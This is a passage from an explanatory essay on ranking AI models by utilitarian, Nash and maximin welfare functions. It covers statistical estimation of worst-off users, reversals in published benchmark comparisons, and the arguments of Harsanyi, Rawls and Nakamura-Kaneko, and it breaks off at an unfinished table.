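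Kawano and colleagues tested a refined version on PRISM, with 63 groups formed by pairing each of the 21 models with each of three types of conversation. Using a tenth of the ratings, they cut the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the average confidence interval narrowed from 15 points to 7. Much of the gain came from extra information, including an AI judge's predicted ratings and the length of the answers. On a separate benchmark, pulling estimates towards a common average without such information barely helped. None of the groups was demographic, so the gain may not carry over to ethnic minorities or age groups.

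Shrinkage can also overcorrect the minimum. Suppose the true scores of 100 users vary around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The true minimum is then about 4.5 on average and the recorded minimum about 3.5. Shrinkage moves every score halfway to 7 and gives a minimum of about 5.2, which overstates how well the AI model serves its worst-off user. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) describes the goal of such methods as the lowest average error across all groups, which is a different goal from getting the lowest score right. An evaluator who needs the minimum can use the fitted statistical model to simulate many plausible sets of true scores and average their minimums. If the statistical model is right, this gives the correct answer of 4.5 on average.

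### Low percentiles and the worst tenth

A simpler remedy is to replace the minimum with a statistic that depends on more users. The table shows the expected results when every true score is 7 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The 10th percentile here is the highest score in the lowest tenth.

| Users | Minimum | 10th percentile | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
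| 100 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Both alternatives are still too low, but they barely change as the test grows beyond 100 users. An evaluator can therefore compare a model tested on 100 users with one tested on 1,000 if the errors are equally large.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face unfamiliar data, scores models that predict star ratings by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still uses that measure. *WILDS* includes at least 75 reviews per reviewer to make each person's accuracy reliable. Even so, if a model were 70 per cent accurate for everyone and each person had 75 reviews, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 63 per cent. The 75-review minimum also excludes people who write few reviews.

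The mean of the worst tenth is better for welfare scoring than the 10th percentile, which ignores how badly the users below it do. With 20 users, the 10th percentile is the second-lowest score. Suppose the two worst-off users score 1 and 5 under one model and 3 and 3 under another, and the other 18 users score the same under both. The 10th percentile ranks the first model higher, by 5 to 3, although the second has generalised Lorenz dominance over it. The mean of the worst tenth is 3 for both. This mean can never rank a model strictly above one that dominates it, because dominance is defined by running totals of the scores from the lowest up, and the mean is one of those totals divided by a fixed number of users.

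*Stylized Meta-Album* tried a similar measure, the mean of the three worst groups, for choosing a classifier's training settings, then judged the resulting classifiers by their accuracy on the single worst group. With 64 groups, choosing by the three worst gave higher worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst on five of six datasets. On bird images, it was 94 per cent instead of 84. Choosing by ordinary average accuracy also beat choosing by the single worst group on four of the six, though many of these differences were small compared with their standard errors. Accuracy on the single worst group was therefore a poor guide for choosing settings, even when the goal was to improve that accuracy. One drawback of averaging a fixed number of groups rather than a fixed share is that three groups are a smaller and more extreme part of 400 than of 64.

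### Confidence intervals for ranks

An evaluator can also report how uncertain each model's rank is. For the sum, the evaluator tests the average difference between users' scores for every pair of models and corrects for the number of tests. If one of 21 models is clearly behind two others and clearly ahead of 15, its rank lies between 3 and 6. The same method works for Nash with differences in log scores, as long as no scores are close to zero.

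It doesn't work for maximin. Neither does the usual alternative, the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded data to see how much a result varies. If the evaluator redraws users, about 63 per cent of the new samples contain the lowest-scoring user, and none can have a lower minimum than the recorded data. If the evaluator redraws each user's ratings instead, the new samples add a second round of error to the first. In the example with 100 users at 7, the minimum would drop again, from about 4.5 to about 3.5.

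Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, documented this second problem for measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with the same true accuracy. In 1,000 simulations, the ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value of 0. With their correction, which subtracts both rounds of error, the interval contained 0 in 99.7 per cent of simulations. But the correction applies to the variance and gives no interval for the minimum.

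With a few groups, an evaluator can build a cautious interval for the minimum from intervals that hold for all groups at once. It runs from the lowest of the lower limits to the lowest of the upper limits. Suppose a model's intervals are 5.8 to 6.2, 5.6 to 6.0 and, for a small group, 3.0 to 8.0. Its true minimum then lies between 3.0 and 6.0. A rival with intervals of 4.8 to 5.2 for every group has a minimum between 4.8 and 5.2. The first model's lowest midpoint is 5.5 and the rival's is 5, but either model could have the higher true minimum because the intervals for the minimum overlap.

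*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) describes the same situation in records of more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. It looked for groups of patients for whom two prediction models disagreed. Estimated disagreement was high in a small group defined by age and heart disease, but too uncertain to make the group a priority. Dropping such groups from the table would make the intervals look better, but Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people whom evaluations already overlook. Collecting more ratings from the small group avoids that risk, and in the example above it is the only way to find out which model has the higher minimum.

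## Do reversals appear in published comparisons of AI systems?

Published comparisons contain reversals, but few studies compute all three scores, and most of those that do use simulated users. In one set of results, the same method ranks first under nearly every welfare function, while the order of the methods below it changes from function to function. In another, a different method ranks first under each function.

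### When the choice of function made little difference

An early experiment with real people found almost no difference between the three functions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write statements that small groups in the UK could agree on. Each participant first wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model then wrote 16 candidate statements, and a separate reward model used each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each one. The researchers combined these predictions with the utilitarian, Nash or maximin function and showed the group the top-scoring candidate. Participants rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

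If the functions worked as intended, the statement chosen by the sum should have had the highest sum of actual ratings, and likewise for the product and the minimum. Three pairs of statements were compared on all three measures, and none of the nine comparisons reliably showed a statement doing better on the measure used to choose it. Eight were consistent with chance. In the ninth, the utilitarian statement had a higher minimum than the statement chosen to maximise the minimum. This may be a false positive, because nine independent tests at the 95 per cent level have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one.

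Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing statements by the sum already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, so the other functions could add little. Their main experiment supports this, because the utilitarian statements beat every baseline on the group's lowest rating as well as on its mean. Everyone in a group also took the same side on about half of the questions before seeing any statement. On 41 per cent of the remaining questions, the model wrote a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

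The reward model's training may be another reason for the null result. The model learned to predict which of two statements the same person would prefer, so its training did not set a common zero across people, just as fitting Bradley-Terry scores separately for each user does not. Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. If they were not, the maximin function may have favored someone other than the worst-off person, which could explain why it did worse on its own criterion.

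*GT-HarmBench* also reports close agreement, but its games provide few opportunities for the three welfare scores to differ. The benchmark has 1,535 scenarios in which two players each choose between two actions, such as limiting autonomous weapons or speeding up their deployment. In 90 per cent of scenarios, the same outcomes have the highest sum, Nash product and minimum of the players' payoffs. The exceptions are all among the 379 scenarios based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down.

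The games are symmetric, so the outcome with the highest total often gives both players the same payoff. When it does, no other outcome can have a higher minimum. For example, if the highest total is 6 and each player gets 3, an outcome that gave both players more than 3 would total more than 6. With only two players, the Nash function must also give the same ranking as the utilitarian and maximin functions whenever those two match.

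Suppose that in Chicken each player gets 3 if both back down, the one who backs down gets 1 and the other gets 5 if only one does, and each gets 0 if neither does. The payoffs sum to 6 in the first two cases, so the utilitarian function ties them, while the product and the minimum favour the equal outcome. *GT-HarmBench* reports that such ties are common in its Chicken scenarios. Much of the remaining 10 per cent is therefore disagreement about ties rather than reversal.

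Because the functions agree so often, *GT-HarmBench* ranks its 15 language models only by how often they choose an outcome with the highest sum. Using another function could change a model's rate by at most ten percentage points. The rates range from 33 to 87 per cent, so most of the order would stay the same. But GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash all score between 63 and 67 per cent, so they could change places.

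### One winner, with reversals below it

A comparison can have the same winner under every welfare function and still contain many reversals. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots to move the way individual users wanted. The users were computer scripts, each with a preferred speed and, in some tasks, a preferred energy use or height. A user's score is 1 when the robot moves exactly as that user wants and falls towards 0 as the movement gets further from that preference, so all scores are positive and on a common scale. The researchers tested two robots on two tasks each, with 12 or 100 users and accurate or noisy feedback, for 16 settings in total.

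The CurriPO method often starts training for a user from a robot that has already learned to satisfy someone else, which helps with requests that are hard to learn from scratch. CurriPO had the highest mean and the highest Nash score in all 16 settings, and the highest minimum in 15. The exception was a one-legged robot with 12 users, accurate feedback, and preferences about both speed and height. In that setting, the IPL method had a minimum of 0.062, compared with 0.037 for CurriPO, although CurriPO's mean was more than twice as high.

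Kim and Choi compared CurriPO with five existing methods. RM learns a model of each user's preferences and trains a separate robot on it by trial and error. RM+RND adds a reward for exploring. VPL shares one preference model across all users. IPL and CPL skip the preference model and learn directly from recorded movements and the users' choices between them. These are the results for the one-legged robot with 12 users, accurate feedback, and preferences about speed alone:

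| Method | Mean | Nash (geometric mean) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurriPO | **0.355** | **0.302** | **0.102** |
| VPL | 0.266 | 0.126 | 0.008 |
| RM+RND | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.008 |
| RM | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.012 |
| IPL | 0.228 | 0.182 | 0.043 |
| CPL | 0.188 | 0.158 | 0.050 |

If CurriPO is excluded, VPL ranks first by the mean, RM by the Nash score and CPL by the minimum. The mean and the minimum rank the five older methods in opposite orders, except that VPL and RM+RND tie on the minimum.

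This setting is the most extreme of the 16, but reversals are common in the others too. RM, RM+RND, IPL and CPL form six pairs in each setting, or 96 in total. Switching from the mean to the minimum reverses the order of 55 pairs, and switching from the mean to the Nash score reverses 27. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the figures average only three runs and many of the minimums differ by a few thousandths. The Nash score contradicted the mean and the minimum for models X and Y even though those two agreed, but this doesn't happen in any of the 96 pairs.

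The reversal between RM and IPL is the most consistent. RM has the higher mean in 14 of the 16 settings, but IPL has the higher minimum in all of them. On the Nash score, IPL leads in 12 settings and RM in three, with one tie. RM does well for users whose requests are easy to learn but fails some others almost completely. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, RM's score stayed at 0.001 even after the researchers raised the training budget from the usual 1.2 million steps to 3.2 million. IPL scores lower for most users, but no user's score is that close to zero.

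In Kim and Choi's results, IPL's minimum fell in all eight combinations of task and feedback when the number of users rose from 12 to 100, for example from 0.062 to 0.019. Its mean and Nash score changed by no more than 0.013. Noise explains only part of the drop in the minimum, since a larger group of users also includes more extreme requests.

The paper's main tables give only the mean, and the other two scores are in an appendix. Someone who read only the main tables would correctly conclude that CurriPO is the best method overall, but would probably also conclude that RM is better than IPL. RM is better only if the evaluator accepts that some users get almost nothing.

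### When each function has its own winner

In a simulation by Ahmed and Ghasemi, each of the three functions gives a different winner. An algorithm repeatedly chooses one option for ten users at once, as when choosing background music for a shared office. It learns by trying two options at a time and recording which one each user prefers. The researchers drew each user's preferences at random, with the favourite scoring 1 and every other option scoring less. The table shows the total of these scores over a run, averaged across 30 runs.

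| Method | Mean | Nash (geometric mean) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | **113,473** | 103,756 | 47,101 |
| Maximise the product, explore first | 110,179 | **107,370** | 70,546 |
| Maximise the product, keep exploring | 109,633 | 106,950 | 71,798 |
| Play a random user's favourite | 100,076 | 98,668 | **73,568** |

The mean and the minimum rank all six pairs of methods in opposite order. Playing a random user's favourite gives the average user 12 per cent less than maximising the sum does, but gives the worst-off user 56 per cent more. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these two methods do not overlap on either measure, so chance is unlikely to explain this reversal. Other differences are less certain. For example, the intervals for the two methods that maximise the product overlap on all three measures.

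The three numbers in the first row may come from different algorithms, because Ahmed and Ghasemi tested two that maximise the sum and report the better result on each measure. The reversal between the mean and the minimum still holds. The algorithm with a mean of 113,473 has a minimum of at most 47,101, so it has the highest mean and the lowest minimum in the table. But its Nash score could be lower than 103,756, so its place above the last row on that measure is less certain.

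Ahmed and Ghasemi also used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 real people, whom they grouped into clusters with similar tastes, treating each cluster as one user. With five clusters, the methods that maximise the product had the highest minimum. With ten, choosing a random cluster's favourite had a slightly higher minimum. The sushi rankings were the same in both cases, so the maximin winner changed only because the grouping did.

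*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trade-off between total output and equality, but does not compute Nash or maximin scores. In the study, 20 language models assign questions to 12 smaller worker models of varying ability. Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of the number of questions each worker receives. It equals 1 if every worker gets the same number and is close to 0 if one worker gets them all. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by fairness.

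| Manager | Efficiency | Fairness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 69.5 | 0.446 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53.9 | 0.594 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 47.6 | 0.637 | 28.5 |
| Rule: favour the best records | **122.2** | 0.250 | 31.2 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 38.9 | **0.959** | **36.5** |

Among the 20 language models, Hunyuan-TurboS is the most efficient, Kimi-K2 is the fairest, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 is the best overall. In 113 of the 190 pairs of models, the more efficient model is the less fair one. The expected number would be 95 if efficiency and fairness were unrelated, so there is a mild trade-off between them.

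The overall score is a product, but it is not a Nash score. It looks more like a welfare function that economists associate with Amartya Sen, which multiplies mean income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. Sen's function calculates both the mean and the inequality from the same incomes, whereas Shi and colleagues' score measures efficiency by what the whole group produces and fairness by how evenly the manager shares out the work.

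The overall ranking also depends on whether the researchers average the two parts of the score before or after multiplying them. Multiplying the published averages for Claude Sonnet 4 gives 33.8, more than the 32.0 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. But Claude Sonnet 4's published overall score is 28.0, which puts it fifth. Shi and colleagues probably multiplied the two parts within each of their 63 simulations and then averaged the results.

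Both simple rules in the table beat all 20 language models on the overall score, and assigning tasks at random beat 15 of them. All 20 also distributed work less evenly than random assignment did. The conference version of the paper (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) again concludes that most of the models favour productivity over equality by default. The workers are also language models, so these results describe how the managers behave, not how well people fare.

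### Why some comparisons agree and others reverse

The studies with few reversals have users who mostly agree, or one system that is far ahead of the rest. Both make it more likely that one system dominates another, which rules out a reversal. To see how much each matters, suppose that one model leads another by the same amount on average for everybody, but that the lead varies independently from user to user with a normal distribution. Write *g* for the average lead and *s* for the standard deviation. The chance that the leading model is ahead for every one of *n* users is then

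$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)^{n},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Average lead, *g*/*s* | 4 users | 12 users | 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 91% | 76% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 98% | 87% |

The ratio rises if the average lead grows or if users differ less in how they compare the two models. Reversals are impossible more often than these figures suggest, because generalised Lorenz dominance does not require a lead with every user. But the figures show why reversals are rare in a small group of people with similar views, as in Bakker and colleagues' experiment, and why they can occur in a large and varied population even when one model is clearly better on average.

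CurriPO's lead is large enough to keep it ahead in nearly every comparison. That would also happen if CurriPO dominated the other methods, but winning on all three scores does not prove dominance. RM and IPL are closer on the mean, and each is better for a different kind of user, so their order depends on the welfare function. Ahmed and Ghasemi draw preferences at random in their main simulation, so an option that suits one user is no more likely than any other to suit the next.

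A simulation's designers decide how much its users agree, so the number of reversals partly depends on that choice. Ahmed and Ghasemi tested the effect of agreement by giving half or 70 per cent of the users the same favourite. As the majority grew, the methods that maximise the sum increasingly sided with it, which lowered the minimum. The methods that maximise the product kept the minimum high and outperformed playing a random user's favourite, which had the highest minimum in the table before the researchers changed the population.

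At the other extreme, people may want opposite things, so any gain for one is a loss for another. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate what happens in such cases. They measure how much a person gains from an AI system's decisions compared with tossing a coin each time. A score of 0 means the system does no better for that person than chance, and a negative score means it tends to decide against them.

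Suppose a system repeatedly makes the same choice between two options. Ann prefers the first option by 2 units and Ben prefers the second by 1. If the system picks the first option with probability *q*, the scores are

$$u_{\text{Ann}} = 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad u_{\text{Ben}} = -\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The sum of Ann's and Ben's scores is *q* − ½, which is highest when the system always picks the first option. Ann then scores 1 and Ben scores −½. The lower of the two scores is highest when *q* is ½. At that point the system is no better than a coin toss, and both score 0. The Nash function gives no useful answer because Ann and Ben never both have positive scores.

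This reversal occurs because Ann and Ben's preferences conflict completely and the utilitarian function gives a higher score to the option preferred by the person who cares more. It does not come from noise or a poor choice of scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximin is a special case of a broader approach that maximises the sum while limiting how much anyone can lose. If Ben may lose at most 0.1, for example, the system picks the first option 60 per cent of the time and Ann gains 0.2. They apply such rules to real people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems, which are thought experiments about sacrificing some people to save others.

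How often reversals occur among chatbots therefore depends on how much their users disagree, and only data from people can settle that.

### What people's votes on chatbots can show

HUMAINE, an evaluation run by the research-recruitment company Prolific, provides the best evidence in these studies that people disagree about chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 chatbots. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better chatbot or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities.

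The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and weighted the results to match census data. They then calculated how many points each chatbot would earn if it faced all 27 rivals once, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of truly being the best of the 28.

The rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or political affiliation. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the older group in both countries.

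In the US, younger adults preferred Magistral Medium to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the oldest group preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a split is necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. Whether the welfare functions would rank the two chatbots differently depends on how much better each group finds its preferred one, which can't be determined from ranks alone.

Using HUMAINE's points instead of ranks would not solve the problem, because points, like win rates, don't measure how well the chatbots serve a group. The 28 chatbots average 13.5 points in every group. Petrova and colleagues also centre their adjustments for each group, which suits their purpose of comparing preferences but means the results can't show whether one group is more satisfied than another.

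Suppose one chatbot earns 18 points from younger adults and 9 from older ones, and another earns 12 from each group. The first has the higher sum (27 to 24) and product (162 to 144), and the second has the higher minimum (12 to 9). Maximin may still favor the first, because the group that gives a chatbot the fewest points isn't necessarily the worst off. If older adults were delighted with all 28 chatbots, the first would serve them very well despite earning only 9 points from them. The younger adults could then be the worst-off users under both chatbots, in which case the first would win under maximin too.

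Ties are a further problem because they can raise a chatbot's lowest group score without improving anyone's experience. A tie gives each chatbot half a point, so more ties bring all of a group's points closer to 13.5. Participants aged 55 or over declared a tie in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, against 9.7 per cent for those aged 18 to 34. The effect would be much larger for the category of trust, ethics and safety, where 65 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie.

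HUMAINE's data also cannot fill an outcome table with one column per person, because participants compare two chatbots at a time and say only which was better. An evaluator could add up these votes but could not compute a meaningful minimum or product from them. PRISM has ratings, but many participants did not rate every model.

None of the studies described here ranks deployed chatbots by all three welfare functions using the same table of outcomes. The studies with real people lack either a full set of ratings or a comparison between different chatbots, and the clearest reversals come from simulated users. The results show that reversals can be frequent when users differ, but not how frequent they are among the chatbots people use.

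## What does an evaluator endorse by choosing one function?

An evaluator who chooses a welfare function accepts a rate at which one user's gain makes up for another user's loss. Model A from the four-user example scores 10 with three users and 1 with the fourth. Under the utilitarian sum, a small gain for the fourth user counts as much as an equal gain for a user at 10. Under Nash it counts ten times as much, and under maximin only the fourth user's gain counts. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over which rate is right, and an evaluator who ranks models by a single function endorses one of the disputed answers.

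### Exchange rates between users

For a power mean with an exponent *p* other than 0, the ranking depends on the sum of the scores' *p*-th powers. Adding a small amount to a score of *u* changes that sum in proportion to $u^{p-1}$. A small gain for user *i* therefore balances a small loss for user *j* when

$$\frac{\text{loss of user } j}{\text{gain of user } i} = \left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{1-p}.$$

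The formula also holds at *p* = 0, because the logarithm of *u* grows at a rate of 1/*u*. For users at *u* = 1 and *u* = 10, the exchange rate is $10^{1-p}$.

| Exponent *p* | Weight of a gain at 1 relative to a gain at 10 | First among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | A |
| 0 (Nash) | 10 | B |
| −1 | 100 | B |
| −5 | 1,000,000 | C |
| falling without limit (maximin) | no upper limit | C |

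Model B overtakes A when the rate passes about 5, and C overtakes B at about 1,000. Within this family, an evaluator who wants C to win must count a small gain for a user at 1 about 1,000 times as heavily as the same gain for a user at 10. Few people would say they hold this view, though anyone who ranks by the minimum acts on a more extreme version of it.

The Nash rate of ten to one applies only to small changes, and the worst-off user gets less priority under Nash scoring as they catch up. Raising user 4 from 1 to 2 under model A doubles the product, which offsets another user's fall from 10 to 5, or five points lost for one gained. Raising user 4 from 1 to 3 offsets a fall from 10 to 3.3, or about 3.3 points lost for each point gained.

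Maximin behaves differently when several users tie for the lowest score. All four users score 5 under model C, so raising only one user's score would leave the maximin score unchanged, while lowering one user's score would reduce the maximin score by the same amount.

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Utilitarians went a long time without an argument for adding up people's welfare. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person but did not say why summing was right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took summing for granted.

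The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Another economist, Abram Bergson, had recommended that people choose the form of their welfare function freely, according to their own values. Harsanyi's theorem leaves much less freedom to anyone who accepts three conditions about risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them for lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities:

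1. What is better for each person follows expected utility theory. Each outcome has a number for that person, called a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and the better lottery is the one with the higher probability-weighted average.
2. What is better overall also follows expected utility theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

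It follows that the overall ranking is the ranking by the sum of people's utilities, once the evaluator has chosen a suitable unit for each person. To see why, write *V* for the overall value of a lottery. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the third condition makes them equally good, so *V* depends only on the list of expected utilities. Now let a coin decide between a lottery with the list *u* and one with the list *v*. Each person's expected utility is the average of the two, and by the second condition so is the overall value:

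$$V\!\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(v).$$

The same holds for a biased coin, and only weighted sums (plus a constant) have this property. The third condition makes every weight positive, and changing each person's unit can make all the weights equal to one.

An evaluator who prefers Nash or maximin has to give up at least one of these conditions. Suppose the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, and one model scores 9 and 1 with two users, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4.9 with both. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each user an expected score of 5, so both users prefer the toss to the third model. But however the coin lands, the product is 9 and the minimum is 1, compared with 24.01 and 4.9 for the third model. An evaluator who judges final outcomes by either function would therefore choose the third model, even though both users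 prefer the toss.

The evaluator could multiply the expected scores instead, which gives the toss 25 and puts it first. This satisfies the users but breaks the second condition, because the toss ranks above both outcomes it can lead to. Some people would accept that violation because tossing a coin gives both users a fair chance. Greaves notes that critics have questioned whether expected utility theory should govern the overall ranking, and that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject the third condition.

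Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, and adding those utilities amounts to adding welfare only if they also measure welfare. Suppose users consider an even chance of saving 1 or 9 hours as good as saving 3 hours for certain, and in general value an even chance of two amounts at their geometric mean. Their utilities are then logarithms of hours. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the evaluator adds these logarithms. If the utilities also share a common unit across users, the sum ranks the models by the product of hours saved, so the same theorem can support the Nash score.

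Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory. Early utilitarians could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but their usage did not determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing utility with some other known quantity, and he then showed that utilitarianism was true on that meaning.

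Her reply may rescue Harsanyi, but it doesn't justify adding up ratings. A rating from 1 to 10 is already a number, and whether it matches a user's utility is an empirical question. An evaluator could test this by asking users to choose between a model they would always rate 5 and one they would rate 1 or 9 with equal probability. Users who are indifferent treat the ratings as utilities over that range.

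In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to train language models on the population's average utility, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify that goal. They show that the standard way of learning from votes, which fits one Bradley-Terry model to everybody, can miss the goal badly. For example, suppose 70 per cent of users prefer one answer by 1 unit and 30 per cent prefer a second answer by 10. The second answer's average utility is 2.3 units higher, but the first wins about 51 per cent of votes, so the standard method ranks the first higher.

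An evaluator who chooses the sum endorses letting a strongly affected minority outweigh a mildly affected majority. But the utilities that Aouad and colleagues average describe how consistently people choose between answers, whereas Harsanyi's describe how people rank gambles. Citing his theorem to justify their average therefore requires assuming that the two kinds of utility match.

### Rawls's argument for maximin

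Harsanyi also argued that a fair judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four users would expect a score of 7.75 under model A, 6.75 under B and 5 under C. If the scores are utilities, that person chooses the model with the highest mean.

John Rawls started from a similar thought experiment but reached a different answer. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagines people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides their talents and place in society. Because nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, he calls the resulting agreement fair. Rawls argues that these people would refuse to gamble with their whole lives and would choose principles that protect them in the worst position they might end up in.

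Rawls defends maximin for the original position, not for most decisions under uncertainty. He says three features of that position favour it: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could leave them with a life they could hardly accept. At least two of these are usually missing when an evaluator compares AI models. The outcome table shows how many users get each score, which supplies the probabilities, and most users would care about the difference between a 5 and a 10. Whether the worst outcomes are unacceptable depends on the product, since a wrong dose from a medical assistant may cause harm that a bad film recommendation doesn't.

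Harsanyi and Rawls each claimed that all rational people behind the veil of ignorance would choose the same rule, but they disagreed about which one. Manski (2025) reviews both arguments in *What is the General Welfare?* and doubts that either shows what society would agree on.

A second argument for maximin, or more exactly for leximin, does not rely on the veil. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed an equity condition for changes that affect only two people's scores. If the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, but the first still ends up no higher than the second, the change does not make things worse, however small the gain and however large the loss. This condition leads to leximin when combined with equal treatment of people and the rule that a change is an improvement if someone gains and no one loses.

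Applying the condition repeatedly shows how strong it is. Each step below raises the worst-off user by 0.1 and cuts one other user from 10 to 1.5.

| Step | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Each step is acceptable under Hammond's condition, so the whole change is too, even though three users lose 8.5 points each so that one can gain 0.3. With smaller steps, a million users could lose points instead of three.

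Moulin reports in *Cardinal Welfarism* that leximin is also the only ordering that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle and keeps its ranking when the same increasing function rescales everybody's scores. The first step shows the link to Hammond. User 4 rises from 1 to 1.1 and user 1 falls from 10 to 1.5. An increasing function can turn the scores 1, 1.1, 1.5 and 10 into 0, 1, 2 and 3. On the new scale, user 4 gains one point and user 1 loses one, which is an ordinary Pigou-Dalton transfer. So someone who believes that only the order of scores has meaning can't object that the loss was larger than the gain.

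Harsanyi attacked maximin in a 1975 response to Rawls, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means taking a flight with a very small chance of a fatal crash. Maximin recommends the dull job, however small that chance, because death is the worst outcome. He objected to maximin between people for a similar reason, which is that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off person even when, as in the three steps above, that person has almost nothing at stake and everyone else has a great deal.

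Rawls's main reply was that he had not proposed maximin for such small-scale decisions. His principle concerns the basic structure of society, its main political and economic institutions. He expected that in a well-run society, large benefits to others would rarely come with so little for the worst-off. Even his sympathisers disagree about how far the principle extends. In *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, Freeman (2024) holds that it applies to much of property and contract law but not to all of tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana would apply it to torts as well.

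The reply defends Rawls's theory but leaves it as weak support for maximin leaderboards. If his followers cannot agree that the principle governs compensation for accidents, an evaluator can't simply borrow it to rank writing assistants. The principle more plausibly applies to a system that a government uses to decide who receives benefits or legal aid, because the institution that runs it could belong to the basic structure. For other systems, the evaluator needs a separate reason to care only about the worst-off user, such as a promise that the product will meet a certain standard for everyone.

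### The case for the Nash score

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, gave the best-known justification for using the product of people's utilities as a rule for society. They assume an "origin", a state that is one of the worst for everyone, and measure each person's utility from there. For example, a user might be indifferent between a model and a gamble that gives an 80 per cent chance of a perfect model and a 20 per cent chance of the origin. The model's score for that user is then 0.8 times the perfect model's.

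Their conditions require the ranking to follow unanimous preferences, treat people alike and avoid sudden jumps. The comparison of two options must also depend only on how people rank gambles among those options and the origin. Those rankings of gambles determine each person's utility except for its unit, so the overall ranking can't depend on anyone's unit. Only ranking by the product of the utilities meets all these conditions.

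Moulin shows what the product recommends using an example in which five people share a radio with five stations. Two of them each like one station that nobody else likes. The other three are more flexible, because each likes two of the remaining three stations. A person's score is the share of time that the radio plays a station they like.

| Rule | Airtime for each station only one person likes | Airtime for each of the other three | Score of each inflexible person | Score of each flexible person |
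|---|---|---|---|---|
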